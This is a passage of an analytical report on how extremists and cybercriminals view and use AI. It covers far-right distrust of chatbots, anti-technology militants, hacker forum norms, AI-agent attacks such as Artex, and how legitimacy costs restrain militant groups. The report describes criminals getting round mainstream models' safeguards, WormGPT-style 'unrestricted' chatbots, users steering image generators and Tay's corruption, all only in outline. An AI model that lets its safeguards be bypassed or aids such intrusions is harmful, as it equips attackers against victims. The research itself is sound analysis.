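Argentino and colleagues found much more suspicion on the far right, where many people believe that corporations and governments constantly watch them. These people admire others who make things themselves, for example with 3D printers. *Siege*, a book by the American neo-Nazi James Mason that many of them treat as a guide, encourages followers to depend less on "system supply chains".

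This suspicion affected what members of the far right praised, but the ICSR case studies don't show it changing what attackers used. Far-right attackers drove ordinary cars and a rented van into crowds, and the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 had scouted one of them with a drone. No far-right attacker had used an armed drone by 2021, but Argentino and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of obtaining suitable explosives in the West. They also concede that most people on the violent far right will buy what they need if they have to.

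Chatbots gave far-right suspicion a more specific target because they produced opinions that users could dislike. For *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner (2024) monitored the message boards 4chan and 8chan, the social network Gab and publications such as the neo-Nazi *Daily Stormer* from April to July 2023. In January 2023, Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, had written that every language model he had worked with had a "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview". Gab users tested ChatGPT with political questions and shared the answers as proof that liberals controlled it. Other users claimed that Jews were using regulation to suppress the views that AI would otherwise express.

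These complaints rest on what far-right users call Tay's Law, the belief that any sufficiently advanced AI becomes a white supremacist unless its makers prevent it. The name comes from Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that learned from the people who talked to it on social media. Users of 4chan flooded it with offensive material, it was soon denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. The far right drew its belief from this episode, which more obviously shows that people can corrupt a system that learns from strangers.

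People who believe Tay's Law distrust AI companies but not AI. They think the technology would agree with them if its makers let it, which gives them a reason to look for a version those makers don't control. *'It's Over! White People are Finished'* (Bowes, 2024) describes the same reasoning on 4chan after Google's Gemini produced pictures of black and Asian people when users wanted white ones. Google apologised in February 2024 for pictures that showed Nazi-era soldiers as people of colour. One 4chan user claimed that Jews would corrupt AI in any case, and concluded that "open source AI is necessary".

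### Making alternatives

Torba drew the same conclusion. In a newsletter quoted by Inkstick, he warned his readers against leaving the technology to "our enemies", and Gab has since released its own chatbot.

Organised groups gave similar advice. For *Global Far-Right Extremist Exploitation of Artificial Intelligence and Alt-Tech*, Allchorn searched 18 public Telegram channels for mentions of AI between October 2023 and February 2024. The channels belonged to 12 groups in Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand, ranging from neo-Nazis to anti-Islam street movements. Probably less than 1 or 2 percent of their posts were about AI, and most of what they wrote about it was hostile. They said that governments and a global elite would use it for control, and that ChatGPT and Google's chatbot had a liberal bias. Only a handful of posts connected AI with immigrants or Jews, which suggests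 that the antisemitic theories on 4chan and the *Daily Stormer* were less common among organised groups. Some groups recommended chatbots with conservative or libertarian leanings, or the models on Hugging Face.

These alternatives are mostly modified versions of models that others have trained, because training a large model from nothing costs far more than such groups can spend. In February 2023, somebody on 4chan leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had given only to selected people. Users were soon sharing altered versions and instructions for making more. Some of the groups in Allchorn's sample had linked the Jewish heritage of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, to lying bots on Facebook. A norm that strictly rejected AI because of who made it would have ruled out LLaMA too. The 4chan users accepted it because they objected to the company's control over the answers, and Meta could not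 control a copy on their own computers.

Islamic State supporters also recommend models that run on a user's own machine, usually because they fear surveillance. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, describes one supporter who used an open-source tool to spread English translations of the group's propaganda. Downloading an open-weight model does not alone show what a militant distrusts, but the model he chooses is more informative. A user who fears surveillance will accept any model that works offline, while one who resents liberal bias will want an altered model. Only someone who objects to the model's origin will refuse a modified copy of Meta's model, and such people are hard to find in any of these studies.

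This kind of distrust can make matters worse for a forecaster, because it moves users from a service whose developer can monitor and suspend accounts to a copy of a model that nobody supervises. They lose some capability, but this hardly matters for propaganda.

### What suspicious people do

Dean (2025), in *AI or Aryan Ideals?*, studied what white supremacists wrote about generative AI and how they used it. He found 850 relevant posts in 38 Telegram channels, posted between January 2018 and April 2024. Many posts did several things, so he coded 1,077 separate instances. People used AI in 447 of these, mostly to make propaganda, and images were by far the most popular product. Another 375 expressed pessimism about AI, and only 91 expressed optimism.

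Much of the pessimism had little to do with who makes AI. Dean classed 199 of the 375 instances as fears for humanity in general, such as mass surveillance. Another 114 described a threat to white people or their movement, including complaints of liberal bias. The other 62 alleged that a hidden elite, "globalist" or Jewish, controlled the technology. Dean explains that white supremacists use AI heavily despite their pessimism because they fear what governments and large companies will do with it, but do not object to using it themselves.

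Sometimes people used AI because they distrusted its makers. In 68 instances, people manipulated a system into giving an answer that suited their story. One asked an image generator for a traditional Viking family, received an image of a black family, and posted it as evidence of a plot against white people. Such posts often included the exact request so that others could repeat it.

Dean chose channels that already contained posts on generative AI, so his figures can't show how many channels ignored it. He also counted instances rather than people, so the figures can't show whether the same people denounced AI and made pictures with it.

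The figure Wells gave for British far-right groups, about 2 percent of posts with AI content, comes from Sibley and Bowes's *Exploiting the Algorithm*, which examined posts on X by seven groups and activists up to 9 May 2025.

| Group or activist | All posts | Posts with AI content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain First | 1,192 | 27 | 2.3% |
| Tommy Robinson | 818 | 16 | 2.0% |
| Patriotic Alternative | 212 | 4 | 1.9% |
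| Active Patriot | 775 | 7 | 0.9% |
| Homeland Party | 551 | 4 | 0.7% |
| Steve Laws | 934 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Truth Hurts | 182 | 0 | 0% |

The seven used AI in 62 of 4,664 posts overall, or 1.3 percent, and only three of them used it in about 2 percent of their posts. The true share may be higher, because most AI content carried no label and Sibley and Bowes had to identify it by eye.

The low figures for January to April do not appear to come from distrust of Grok, the chatbot built into X, although several of these people complained loudly about it. Paul Golding, the leader of Britain First, did not post that Grok leaned to the left until 3 May, six days before the count ended, so his complaint cannot explain the earlier figures. It may have raised the total, since one of the two peaks in AI posting came on 7 May, when Golding and a colleague were writing about their use of Grok. There is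 also no count for ordinary political accounts in the same months, so we cannot tell whether 1.3 percent was unusually low.

Golding's followers replied that Grok was "woke" or that Jews owned it, and some called for a boycott of Elon Musk, who owns X. Others said they had given up Grok because ChatGPT was less biased. Two years earlier, far-right users had condemned ChatGPT on the same grounds. Because this norm shifts so easily from one chatbot to another, it is unlikely to keep anyone away from AI for long.

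Elsewhere the far right has used AI freely. ISD's *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025) found 883 posts with AI-generated content from German far-right accounts since April 2023. In Britain, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported that the far-right party Advance UK had bought its main by-election video from the anonymous collective behind Danny Bones, a popular anti-immigrant rapper who is entirely AI-generated.

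Parties and online activists depend on publicity in a way that small armed groups don't. The evidence on violent groups is thinner but points the same way. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) includes neo-Nazis among the violent extremists who increasingly use AI, for planning attacks as well as for propaganda. In a June 2026 analysis quoted by DW, Neves and a colleague described extremists sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, and so paying the company that makes it. DW does not specify which movement these subscribers belonged to, but supporters of the Islamic State and of right-wing groups were both discussing how to use AI.

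### Militants who reject technology itself

Some militants object to AI in a way that no alternative model could satisfy, because they oppose anyone making it, not just liberals or Jews. Their best-known forerunner is Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, who fought a one-man war against technology from 1978 until 1996. His successors include some anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. Lubrano (2026) explains in *A Silent Escalation* that they tend to see technology as a single "mega-machine" in which every part depends on the others and people are cogs. On this view, no part of the machine can be neutral, whereas the jihadists regard a phone as neutral.

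The attack that drew most attention to such ideas came in April 2026, when a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the complaint quoted by Fortune (2026), the suspect then went to the company's headquarters and told security staff that he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police found a document setting out his opposition to AI. In July, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing and, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), details emerged about his mental health.

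Lubrano sees the attack as one step in a quiet escalation. Around the same time, a shooting in Indianapolis was reportedly linked to a dispute over a data centre, and an anarchist cell allegedly cut the power to arms factories near Bourges in France. Italian police detained a man in Rome on suspicion of planning attacks inspired by Kaczynski. Earlier in the year, the German group Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin, leaving thousands without electricity. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, also reports more direct threats against policymakers and people associated with AI. But Lubrano acknowledges that nobody has a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, so the size of the increase is a matter of judgement. He also warns against treating the many peaceful critics of AI and data centres as extremists.

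These attackers did not all have the same beliefs. Tech Policy Press reports that the suspect in the Altman case thought AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". It compares him with the Zizians, a cult-like American group linked to six deaths, whose leader also came to see AI as a threat to humanity. A person with that fear may not object to other technology, such as cars or telephones. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies extremism, told a panel covered by The National (2026) that business leaders feed such desperation when they describe AI as inevitable and certain to change everything.

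Such people clearly use at least one of the tools they condemn, social media. Jordyn Abrams, in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), distinguishes movements whose whole aim is to destroy technology from those, such as parts of the far right, that are hostile to it among other grievances. Both spread their message on social media. The man detained in Rome allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers. ITS, an eco-extremist group that began in Mexico, declared war on technology and civilisation in an online communiqué, according to HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*. The anarchist magazine *325* denies that advanced technologies are neutral tools, but its latest issue has circulated online as a PDF since September 2025, according to Lubrano's *Back to Basics* (2025).

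Kaczynski's manifesto, which *The Washington Post* printed in 1995, gave opponents of technology an excuse to use it. The manifesto argued that revolutionaries could not attack the system without some modern technology, if only to spread their message, but that they should use it solely for that attack.

The evidence is much weaker for AI. Lubrano calls AI a prime symbol of what these militants fear, and his survey of the 2026 attacks mentions no attacker who used a chatbot. That would fit with AI being the technology they are least willing to use, but burning a cable doesn't require a chatbot, and a militant who had consulted one would have good reason to hide it from his comrades. A better test would be a task where AI offers an obvious advantage, such as translating communiqués for sympathisers abroad. If cells that publish in several languages kept translating by hand for years, the most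 likely reason would be a prohibition on AI.

Even a sincere prohibition on AI might not prevent its most dangerous uses. Read literally, Kaczynski's exemption lets his followers use AI to attack the technological system, but not for convenience or pleasure. An admirer who obeyed it could still ask a chatbot for help with sabotaging a data centre.

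## Skill and reputation among cybercriminals

Many hackers look down on people who depend on AI, though hackers have no doctrine against it. Their standing with one another rests on technical skill, and a program that writes code for a beginner makes it harder to tell who is skilled. This norm is unwritten, unlike the rules ransomware gangs write for their affiliates, and forum members enforce it almost entirely through ridicule.

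### How skill became a ranking

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces the norm to the 1980s and early 1990s, when small groups of enthusiasts built their own tools, broke into corporate and government systems, and admired mastery and experiment. As more people came online in the 1990s, a hierarchy formed, with a small elite of established hackers above the "skids" (short for script kiddies), who ran other people's programs without understanding them.

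The cybercrime business has since moved away from this ideal. Sellers found that renting out attacks as a service paid better than selling the software, and most offenders now rely on ready-made code, templates and scripts. Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill now matters little to the economics of cybercrime but still matters a good deal for reputation. Well before ChatGPT existed, forum members were arguing that people who sold website attacks for hire were not real hackers.

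AI could therefore have appealed to hackers, who like taking new technology apart, or threatened them, because it might let an unskilled hacker pass for an expert. Hughes and colleagues found both reactions, as they had expected.

### What forum members wrote up to the end of 2025

Hughes and colleagues drew their evidence from CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has gathered from forums and chat channels. The posts cover subjects from hacking to romance scams and cheating at video games. The researchers searched them for terms such as "GPT" and "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. After they discarded threads that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, 97,895 threads remained, the latest from 10 December 2025. That figure overstates how much people talked about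 AI, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt".

Two researchers read 3,203 of the threads. They took 300 at random, 300 spread across topics that software had identified, and 2,603 that a language model had picked out as relevant to vibe coding. About a fifth of the model's picks were unrelated to it. The rest were longer and more detailed than typical threads, and would have been misleading on their own because they left out uses of AI that the random samples showed were far more common. The reading is therefore a good guide to what members argued about, but a poor basis for estimating how many held each view.

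Members often mocked people who posted attempts to make criminal tools with AI. In early 2025 one user explained how to use DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to disguise malware. Another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a security analyst could do the day's work in an hour. The joke was at least partly about quality, so it does not show that the critic would have objected to AI-written code that worked.

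Other members worried about what AI would do to their abilities. One had tried several tools to save time on repetitive code, and found that writing such code kept a programmer in practice. This user advised against AI for anyone who cared about quality, but thought it was good enough for people churning out scams, and probably for phishing.

Chatbots also disrupted how members earn respect. Some people used them to write long explanations of basic security concepts and build a reputation with little effort, which irritated the regulars. "Forums are inherently human," one wrote in late 2025. Several forums were losing users and tried to revive interest with their own chatbots. Some members approved, but others called the additions garbage, and one owner appeared to be banning the harshest critics.

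Members had broadly agreed that paying for a ready-made attack was low-skilled, but they could not agree whether using AI was lazy. Some called it a shortcut for people who had not learned to program. Others replied that only people who had learned to program could get anything useful out of it. The second view preserves the ranking by skill and adds directing an AI system to the skills that count. Hughes and colleagues considered the dispute unresolved at the end of 2025.

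Hostility to AI was rarer on the more exclusive forums than the mockery suggests. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) studied 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025, including some that vet their members or admit them only by invitation. Doubts about AI's real value made up 8.8 percent of the coded material, complaints that AI was lowering the quality of information 4.8 percent, and outright rejection only 0.8 percent. One of the few who rejected it wrote, "Use a crutch if you can't walk on your own. I can run." Another, who argued that good malware needs new ideas that AI cannot supply, added that this argument might just be a way of protecting a job.

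In March 2025 members of Exploit.in, one of the elite forums, asked for an AI section, and the administrators created one. One supporter called AI "an integral part of our work". This was close to endorsement on the scale of four degrees of adoption, and Exploit.in had more technical prestige to lose than most communities.

### Where AI paid

Hughes and colleagues found the clearest gains from AI in work that had never carried much prestige. People who earn advertising money from low-quality websites used language models to fill them with text. Others generated e-books, or ran social media accounts whose less predictable behavior made them harder for platforms to detect. Romance scammers used AI to write messages, create pictures and clone voices. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that Dupont also expects fraud to benefit from AI sooner than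 malware writing.

Many of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still required a lot of manual editing. AI also hurt some of the people using it. Google's AI summaries drew visitors away from the spam websites, and romance scammers complained that lonely people were turning to chatbots instead.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this pattern. It counted how many of 373,024 posts and comments mentioned AI, across nine communities on Dread, a large English-language dark web forum, between February 2018 and January 2026. Hackers, not fraudsters, talked about AI the most.

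| Subject of the community or communities | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of all posts and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 682 | 1.04% |
| Forged identity documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Fraud techniques | 286 | 0.17% |
| Stolen card data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Attacks on bank accounts | 3 | 0.05% |
| Money laundering | 5 | 0.04% |

The two studies cover different kinds of fraud. Hughes and colleagues found AI useful for spam websites, bot accounts and romance scams, but none of the nine Dread communities is devoted to these. How much a community discusses AI is also a poor measure of how much its members use it. Hackers discuss tools because tools are their subject, but a fraudster who has a chatbot polish a message has little reason to post about it.

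Sundriyal and colleagues also compared the number of replies to AI posts and other posts after ChatGPT's release. In the card-data community, posts about AI received a median of eight comments, against four for other posts. In the hacking community, the numbers were about the same, which Sundriyal and colleagues take as a sign that AI had become routine there. Reply counts don't show whether the replies were friendly, but if AI had scandalised hackers, posts about it would probably have received more replies than other posts.

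### The first half of 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their sample to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads going back to November 2022. They read 575 of these threads to see what had changed since January.

Forum members had begun to adopt Claude, Anthropic's model, for vibe coding on a large scale. They mostly used it for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs, such as websites and scripts, and much less for attack tools. Many beginners complained that they could not get it to produce anything useful, and more people complained that AI-written projects had become hard to maintain. Members requested and advertised AI "skills", and scammers sold fake access to Claude. Some members announced programs they had finished with AI's help, then found that nobody would pay for them. Producing software quickly had become a baseline ability that gave members no particular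 advantage.

AI coding help was now normal on general forums but remained controversial on coding forums, where it breached members' values and many posters claimed to recognise AI-written code by its style. Members of fraud forums said little about craft. Like small-time marketers, they talked about advertising, sales figures and attracting "mugs".

The norm therefore survived mass adoption only in the communities that already cared most about programming. Hughes and colleagues did not measure whether members of the coding forums used AI less than others or just admitted to it less often.

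### Whether the norm or the results slowed adoption

Criminals began using Claude for coding in large numbers at about the same time as legitimate software companies did. Contempt for AI doesn't appear to have held hackers back for long, since they would otherwise probably have lagged behind firms whose managers were urging employees to use it. Some professional programmers had similar doubts, however, and may have been slow to adopt AI for similar reasons.

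The pattern of who benefited from AI tools is also evidence that the norm was not the main obstacle. A norm that prizes skill should deter skilled people most, yet they benefited most. Novices had less reputation to protect but got little from the tools, because they couldn't tell what to ask for or find the mistakes in the answers, and because ready-made scripts already did what they wanted. Hughes and colleagues add that underground groups have little money or expertise for research, and that many newcomers join for the company of other hackers, which a chatbot cannot replace.

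Safeguards limited members' use of AI more than ridicule did. Up to 2024, sellers advertised "dark" chatbots such as WormGPT, supposedly without restrictions, but the developers of one admitted that it was no better than ChatGPT with its safeguards bypassed. Members then concentrated on getting round the safeguards of mainstream models. By late 2024 they were complaining that working methods were hard to find and often failed within days. Models that ran on their own computers did not have this problem, but they were slower and much less capable. Members also complained of reaching usage limits on the main services and traded accounts. Their efforts to get access suggest that they did not regard AI tools as beneath them.

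Differences between forums offer some evidence that the norm affects AI adoption. Members accepted AI more readily on fraud and general forums, where skill counts for less, than on coding forums, where it counts for most. But AI was also better at writing persuasive messages than malware, so its usefulness could explain much of the difference. Wells's comparison of criminals with terrorists had the same weakness.

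The norm's clearest effect may be on what people say. Hughes and colleagues argue that if anyone had made real gains with AI in technical crime, evidence would appear on the forums, because demonstrating a repeatable method would bring prestige. This is reasonable for fraud but less convincing for malware, where people who posted such methods were often laughed at and skilled authors had good reason to keep quiet about using AI.

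Evidence from an AI company suggests that a good deal of private use did go unreported. Mishcon de Reya (2026), a law firm, summarised an Anthropic analysis of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3 percent had used AI to write malware, but Hughes and colleagues found no credible report on the forums of AI meaningfully improving malicious code. Anthropic selected the accounts because of their misuse, so the percentage doesn't measure how common such use is among criminals, and the malware may not have been any good. Still, at least several hundred people were using AI for a task that forum discussion suggested was hardly worth the effort.

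### Who writes on the forums

The CrimeBB forums are open to anyone, so they attract beginners and people who enjoy talking about crime. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't cover invitation-only groups, larger criminal organisations or people who communicate only in private. Some communities may also have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube.

On the forum Dread, 8.8 percent of users wrote 48.4 percent of the posts and comments. The typical user among the rest contributed twice and was active for less than a day. A forum's apparent view of AI is therefore largely the view of its most active members.

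Dupont and colleagues reduced the bias towards beginners by including elite forums, and judged that participants in about a third of their threads showed high technical expertise. They still warn that experts keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves and that an unknown number of posters are undercover security analysts. They judged that criminal use of AI was still at an experimental stage in the first half of 2025. Scorn for AI on an open forum is weak evidence that capable criminals are avoiding it.

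### The rise in attacks since September 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post about attacks that rely on AI agents, systems that carry out several steps towards a goal on their own. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen these attacks increase across several sectors since September. Attackers were combining software that security testers had designed to probe their clients' defences with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

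The most prominent of these programs was Artex. *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) describes findings by the security company Check Point that an attacker could set an objective and leave Artex's agents to pursue it. In a laboratory test by the Dutch cyber agency, Artex took over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2 (YAC News, *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says*, 2026). *Criminals are using ARTEX AI agents to speed up cyberattacks, FBI warns* (Arntz, 2026) reports that some real intrusions reached privileged access within three hours. Artex's author withdrew it on 8 October, but the FBI warned that copies and a paid edition remained in use (YAC News, *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says*, 2026).

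The NCSC emphasised that the attackers exploited old weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents' advantages were speed, exhaustive searching and low cost. This fits the earlier finding that poor results had held criminals back, because agents removed several of the obstacles that forum members had complained about. In 2025 one member refused to let AI work on a project unsupervised, partly because it would use up all the paid credit within a day. By the autumn of 2026 an unsupervised attack could cost a few euros. Attackers who used the improved open models also largely avoided the safeguards that had frustrated many users.

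Forum opinion had only partly shifted before the rise. General forums had accepted AI for ordinary coding by the first half of 2026. In June, *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reported that the security company Sophos had analysed underground forums and found that hackers feared losing work to AI. They would fear this only if they expected the tools to be good. The same month, *Infosecurity Europe* (Muncaster, 2026) described a surge in the sale of AI crime tools on the dark web, though the account came from Halcyon, a company that sells protection against cybercrime.

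The coding forums were still hostile to AI in July, yet attacks rose two months later. Forum posts also gave little indication of how the attacks would work. Up to July, Hughes and colleagues found only some discussion of AI agents, mostly about automating dull administrative tasks and running bots. Cheaper and better tools explain the timing of the rise without a change in opinion. Opinion might have changed in August, after the sample ended, but that alone would not have made a €2 attack possible.

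Some of the attackers may never have shared the norm. The FBI attributed the use of Artex to state-sponsored groups as well as criminals, and other attackers may be newcomers who do not care about a forum's respect and so are not deterred by its ridicule. The rise may also look larger than it is because these programs are noisy and easy to detect, and Martin's account gives no count of attacks.

The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a summary of the CrimeBB study published before the rise, gave industry the message "don't panic yet". That was a fair reading of the forums, but it was out of date within months. An earlier NCSC assessment was a better forecast, predicting that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws and would increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. A forecaster could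 have reached that conclusion without knowing hackers' opinions of AI.

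## The judgement of supporters and rivals

A hacker ridiculed on a forum loses some respect and little else, but a militant group can lose far more when people disapprove of it, because it relies on others for recruits, money and shelter. The legitimacy cost of a method is the recruits, money, shelter or standing a group loses when its audience condemns that method. The audience can include members, sympathisers, rival groups and the people the group lives among.

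Losing legitimacy restrains a group only if people learn of an act, believe the group did it, and think it wrong by standards they expect the group to meet. Some of them must then stop giving money, hiding fighters or volunteering. The leaders must notice the lost support, blame it on the method, and have enough control to make their members stop using it. Leaders who foresee the loss may avoid the method from the start, which leaves outsiders little to observe.

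A commander who thinks a method is lawful may still forbid it because his supporters object to it, and he will probably allow it again once their support matters less.

Rivalry can have the opposite effect. In outbidding, groups competing for the same supporters use more extreme methods to show that they are the most committed or feared. A group gains if this impresses the minority it hopes to recruit, even if most people are appalled. Zech and Kelly, in *Off With Their Heads*, see a similar dynamic among Mexican drug cartels, whose competition seems to have made them more brutal. Authorities connected at least 186 beheadings to drug violence in 2008. The cartels wanted rivals, police officers and local people to fear them, and needed anyone's approval less.

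### Al-Zarqawi's videos

On 11 May 2004 a jihadist group in Iraq, the forerunner of the Islamic State, released a video of its leader, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, beheading Nicholas Berg, an American engineer. Orton (2017), in *The First Islamic State Beheading Video*, counts eight more such killings up to October 2004, most of them by al-Zarqawi. Admirers called him the "Shaykh of the Slaughterers". That October he swore allegiance to Osama bin Laden, and his group became al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq.

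On 9 July 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, wrote to al-Zarqawi about how he was running the war. *Zawahiri Letter Summary*, a digest from the US military academy at West Point, lists five pieces of advice: consult more factions, unite the fighters, seek unity with religious scholars, stop attacking Shia Muslims, and limit excessive violence. Al-Zawahiri argued that most Muslims did not understand the reasons for the violence and would turn against what they saw in the news, but he did not argue that it was unlawful. He cited the Taliban, who had shut most Afghans out of government. When the Americans invaded, the population would not defend them. He warned al-Zarqawi not to mistake the praise of "zealous and devout youth" for the opinion of Muslims in general. He also suggested killing captives by shooting them instead.

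The letter is probably genuine. The US government expressed the "highest confidence" in it in a release reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (2005). Hudson Institute's *The Zawahiri Letter and the Strategy of Al-Qaeda* cautioned that textual analysis alone could not prove its authenticity. But according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Letter Exposes New Leader* (2010), a senior al-Qaeda figure known as Atiyah later sent al-Zarqawi a similar rebuke and confirmed that al-Zawahiri had written to him.

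Al-Zawahiri's letter cannot have stopped the videos, because by Orton's account the group filmed its last beheading, that of the Japanese hostage Shosei Koda, on 29 October 2004, more than eight months before al-Zawahiri wrote. Garamone (2005) also reported, in *Al Qaeda Leader's Letter Questions Zarqawi Tactics*, that US intelligence intercepted the letter before it reached al-Zarqawi, though he could have read it once Washington published it in October 2005. Koda was killed after al-Zarqawi's oath but about two months before bin Laden formally accepted it. The timing suggests that al-Zarqawi gave up the videos to join al-Qaeda, whose leaders had never liked them. If so, a handful of senior men restrained him, and public opinion mattered only because it worried them. But the group may also have stopped because in November 2004 it lost Fallujah, where al-Zarqawi had killed Berg, and then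 had fewer safe places to hold and film hostages.

The group may not have stopped completely either. The New York Sun's *‘Jihadi Porn’ Puts Beheadings Online* lists Egyptian and Algerian envoys among the victims in videos from July 2005, and al-Zarqawi's organisation had claimed those killings. The two accounts may differ because some hostage videos did not show the death. Other insurgents in Iraq certainly continued. Truthdig's *Insurgents Post New Beheading Video* carries an Associated Press report of a beheading video posted soon after al-Zarqawi's death in June 2006.

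Al-Zarqawi gave up the videos but did not become cautious in general. His men bombed three hotels in Amman, Jordan, in November 2005. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Atiyah's Letter to Zarqawi* reports Atiyah's complaint that attacks like these had alienated fellow Sunnis and reduced support for al-Qaeda. The complaint is good evidence that al-Qaeda's leaders believed they were losing legitimacy. The bombings also show that a group can abandon one shocking method and keep killing by other means.

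### The Islamic State outbids al-Qaeda

The Islamic State revived beheading videos on 19 August 2014 with footage of the killing of American journalist James Foley. It had broken with al-Qaeda earlier that year and was competing with al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, the al-Nusra Front, for fighters who could join only one of them. Zech and Kelly argue that beheading gave the Islamic State a distinctive brand and tied it to al-Zarqawi, whose heir it claimed to be. The most extreme position might repel moderates, but it attracted young and impressionable recruits.

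Other groups responded as outbidding would predict. In Algeria a little-known group beheaded a French hostage after the Islamic State called for attacks on Westerners. Several senior Pakistani Taliban officials declared allegiance in October 2014, and the Egyptian group Ansar Bait al-Maqdis followed in November. Yet the Islamic State had captured much of northern Iraq and declared a caliphate that summer, and those victories would have drawn allies without any videos. Zech and Kelly add that many potential recruits dismissed the reports of mass killings as a Western smear, so those who joined did so despite the brutality or without knowing about it.

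The number of execution videos kept rising after the split with al-Qaeda. IntelCenter's *Significant Decline in Islamic State (IS) Execution Videos* (2017) counted 125 in 2015, up from 11, then 117 in 2016 and 32 in the first half of 2017. The drop came as the group was losing its cities, so it probably had fewer captives and film crews. Competition with al-Nusra only partly explains the peak. The Islamic State killed far more Syrians and Iraqis than foreigners, and Zech and Kelly report that some communities surrendered out of fear. Social media also strengthened the incentive. Cragin's *Old Becomes New Again* dates the change in how jihadists used foreign hostages to 2012, before the Islamic State's campaign, when groups could show their violence to an audience without relying on journalists. She argues that this intensified competition between them.

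In December 2014, Nasser bin Ali al-Ansi, a commander in al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, rejected the Islamic State's filmed beheadings as a "big mistake", according to Gulf News' *Al Qaida commander denounces Daesh beheadings*. He said bin Laden had told him in 2001 to stress to militants in the Philippines that they must not record brutality. If that is true, the rule predates al-Zarqawi's videos and the backlash against them. But al-Ansi was competing with the Islamic State and had reason to make al-Qaeda's position look long-standing. The rule also did more to protect al-Qaeda's image than its hostages. The weekend before al-Ansi's interview appeared, his own branch had shot Luke Somers, an American hostage, as commandos approached. The al-Nusra Front had just published a photograph of a kneeling Lebanese captive with a gun aimed at his head.

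The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* argues that when one jihadist group moderates, others in the movement are more likely to criticise it than to imitate it. Even so, al-Qaeda has not lost out to the Islamic State. Clarke and Broekaert (2026), in the edited volume *25 Years After 9/11*, cite an American intelligence estimate of 15,000 to 28,000 fighters for al-Qaeda and its affiliates, against 12,000 to 18,000 for the Islamic State and its affiliates. Local wars in Africa probably explain these numbers much better than either group's policy on videos does.

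### The IRA's forced bombers

On 24 October 1990 the Provisional IRA forced three men to drive bombs to British army posts while its members held their families hostage. One driver, Patsy Gillespie, a kitchen worker at an army base, died with five soldiers at a checkpoint at Coshquin, near Derry. A second bomb killed a soldier near Newry, though the driver escaped, and the third failed to explode. The IRA regarded civilians who worked for the army as collaborators, but the drivers belonged to the Catholic population it claimed to defend.

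*The Moral Parameters of Violence* (2021) argues that this mattered because the IRA could not decide from ideology alone what was permissible. In its account, the IRA was in an undeclared negotiation with several audiences and often learned where the limits lay only by crossing them. The paper notes that the IRA attempted the method only once more, without success, in November 1990.

This is better evidence than al-Zarqawi's videos that a method can damage a group's legitimacy, because the IRA had little military reason to stop. It had killed six soldiers in one night while losing very little itself, and it still had the volunteers, explosives and leaders it needed to continue. The failure in November may have contributed, but groups often repeat a method after one failure, and the IRA had tolerated many failed bombs of other kinds. By 1990 its political wing, Sinn Féin, also needed votes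 from the people the method appalled.

*Missing their mark* (Bloom and Horgan, 2008) uses the IRA's proxy bombs to show that an attack that looks like martyrdom can be something else. The IRA had found drivers without asking any member to die. The form of an attack can therefore mislead anyone trying to judge a group's intentions. The proxy bombs failed as a method because of how people outside the organisation judged them.

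Other cases show the limits of that judgement. In March 1993 IRA bombs killed two children in the English town of Warrington, causing widespread public anger. A month later the IRA set off a huge lorry bomb at Bishopsgate, in London's financial district. The Independent concluded that the backlash had not stopped the campaign. Most of the angry people lived in England, where the IRA had few supporters to lose, and it could keep bombing while choosing commercial targets. In the Republic of Ireland, where its members needed shelter, an IRA standing order prohibited military action.

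The IRA could also avoid losing legitimacy by denying responsibility. In its newspaper, it denied in 1971 that it had shot a child in Belfast, and in 1972 that it had bombed the Abercorn restaurant. Historians later attributed both attacks to the IRA. When supporters believed the denials, they had no reason to blame the IRA, and it had no reason to change.

### Weapons of mass destruction

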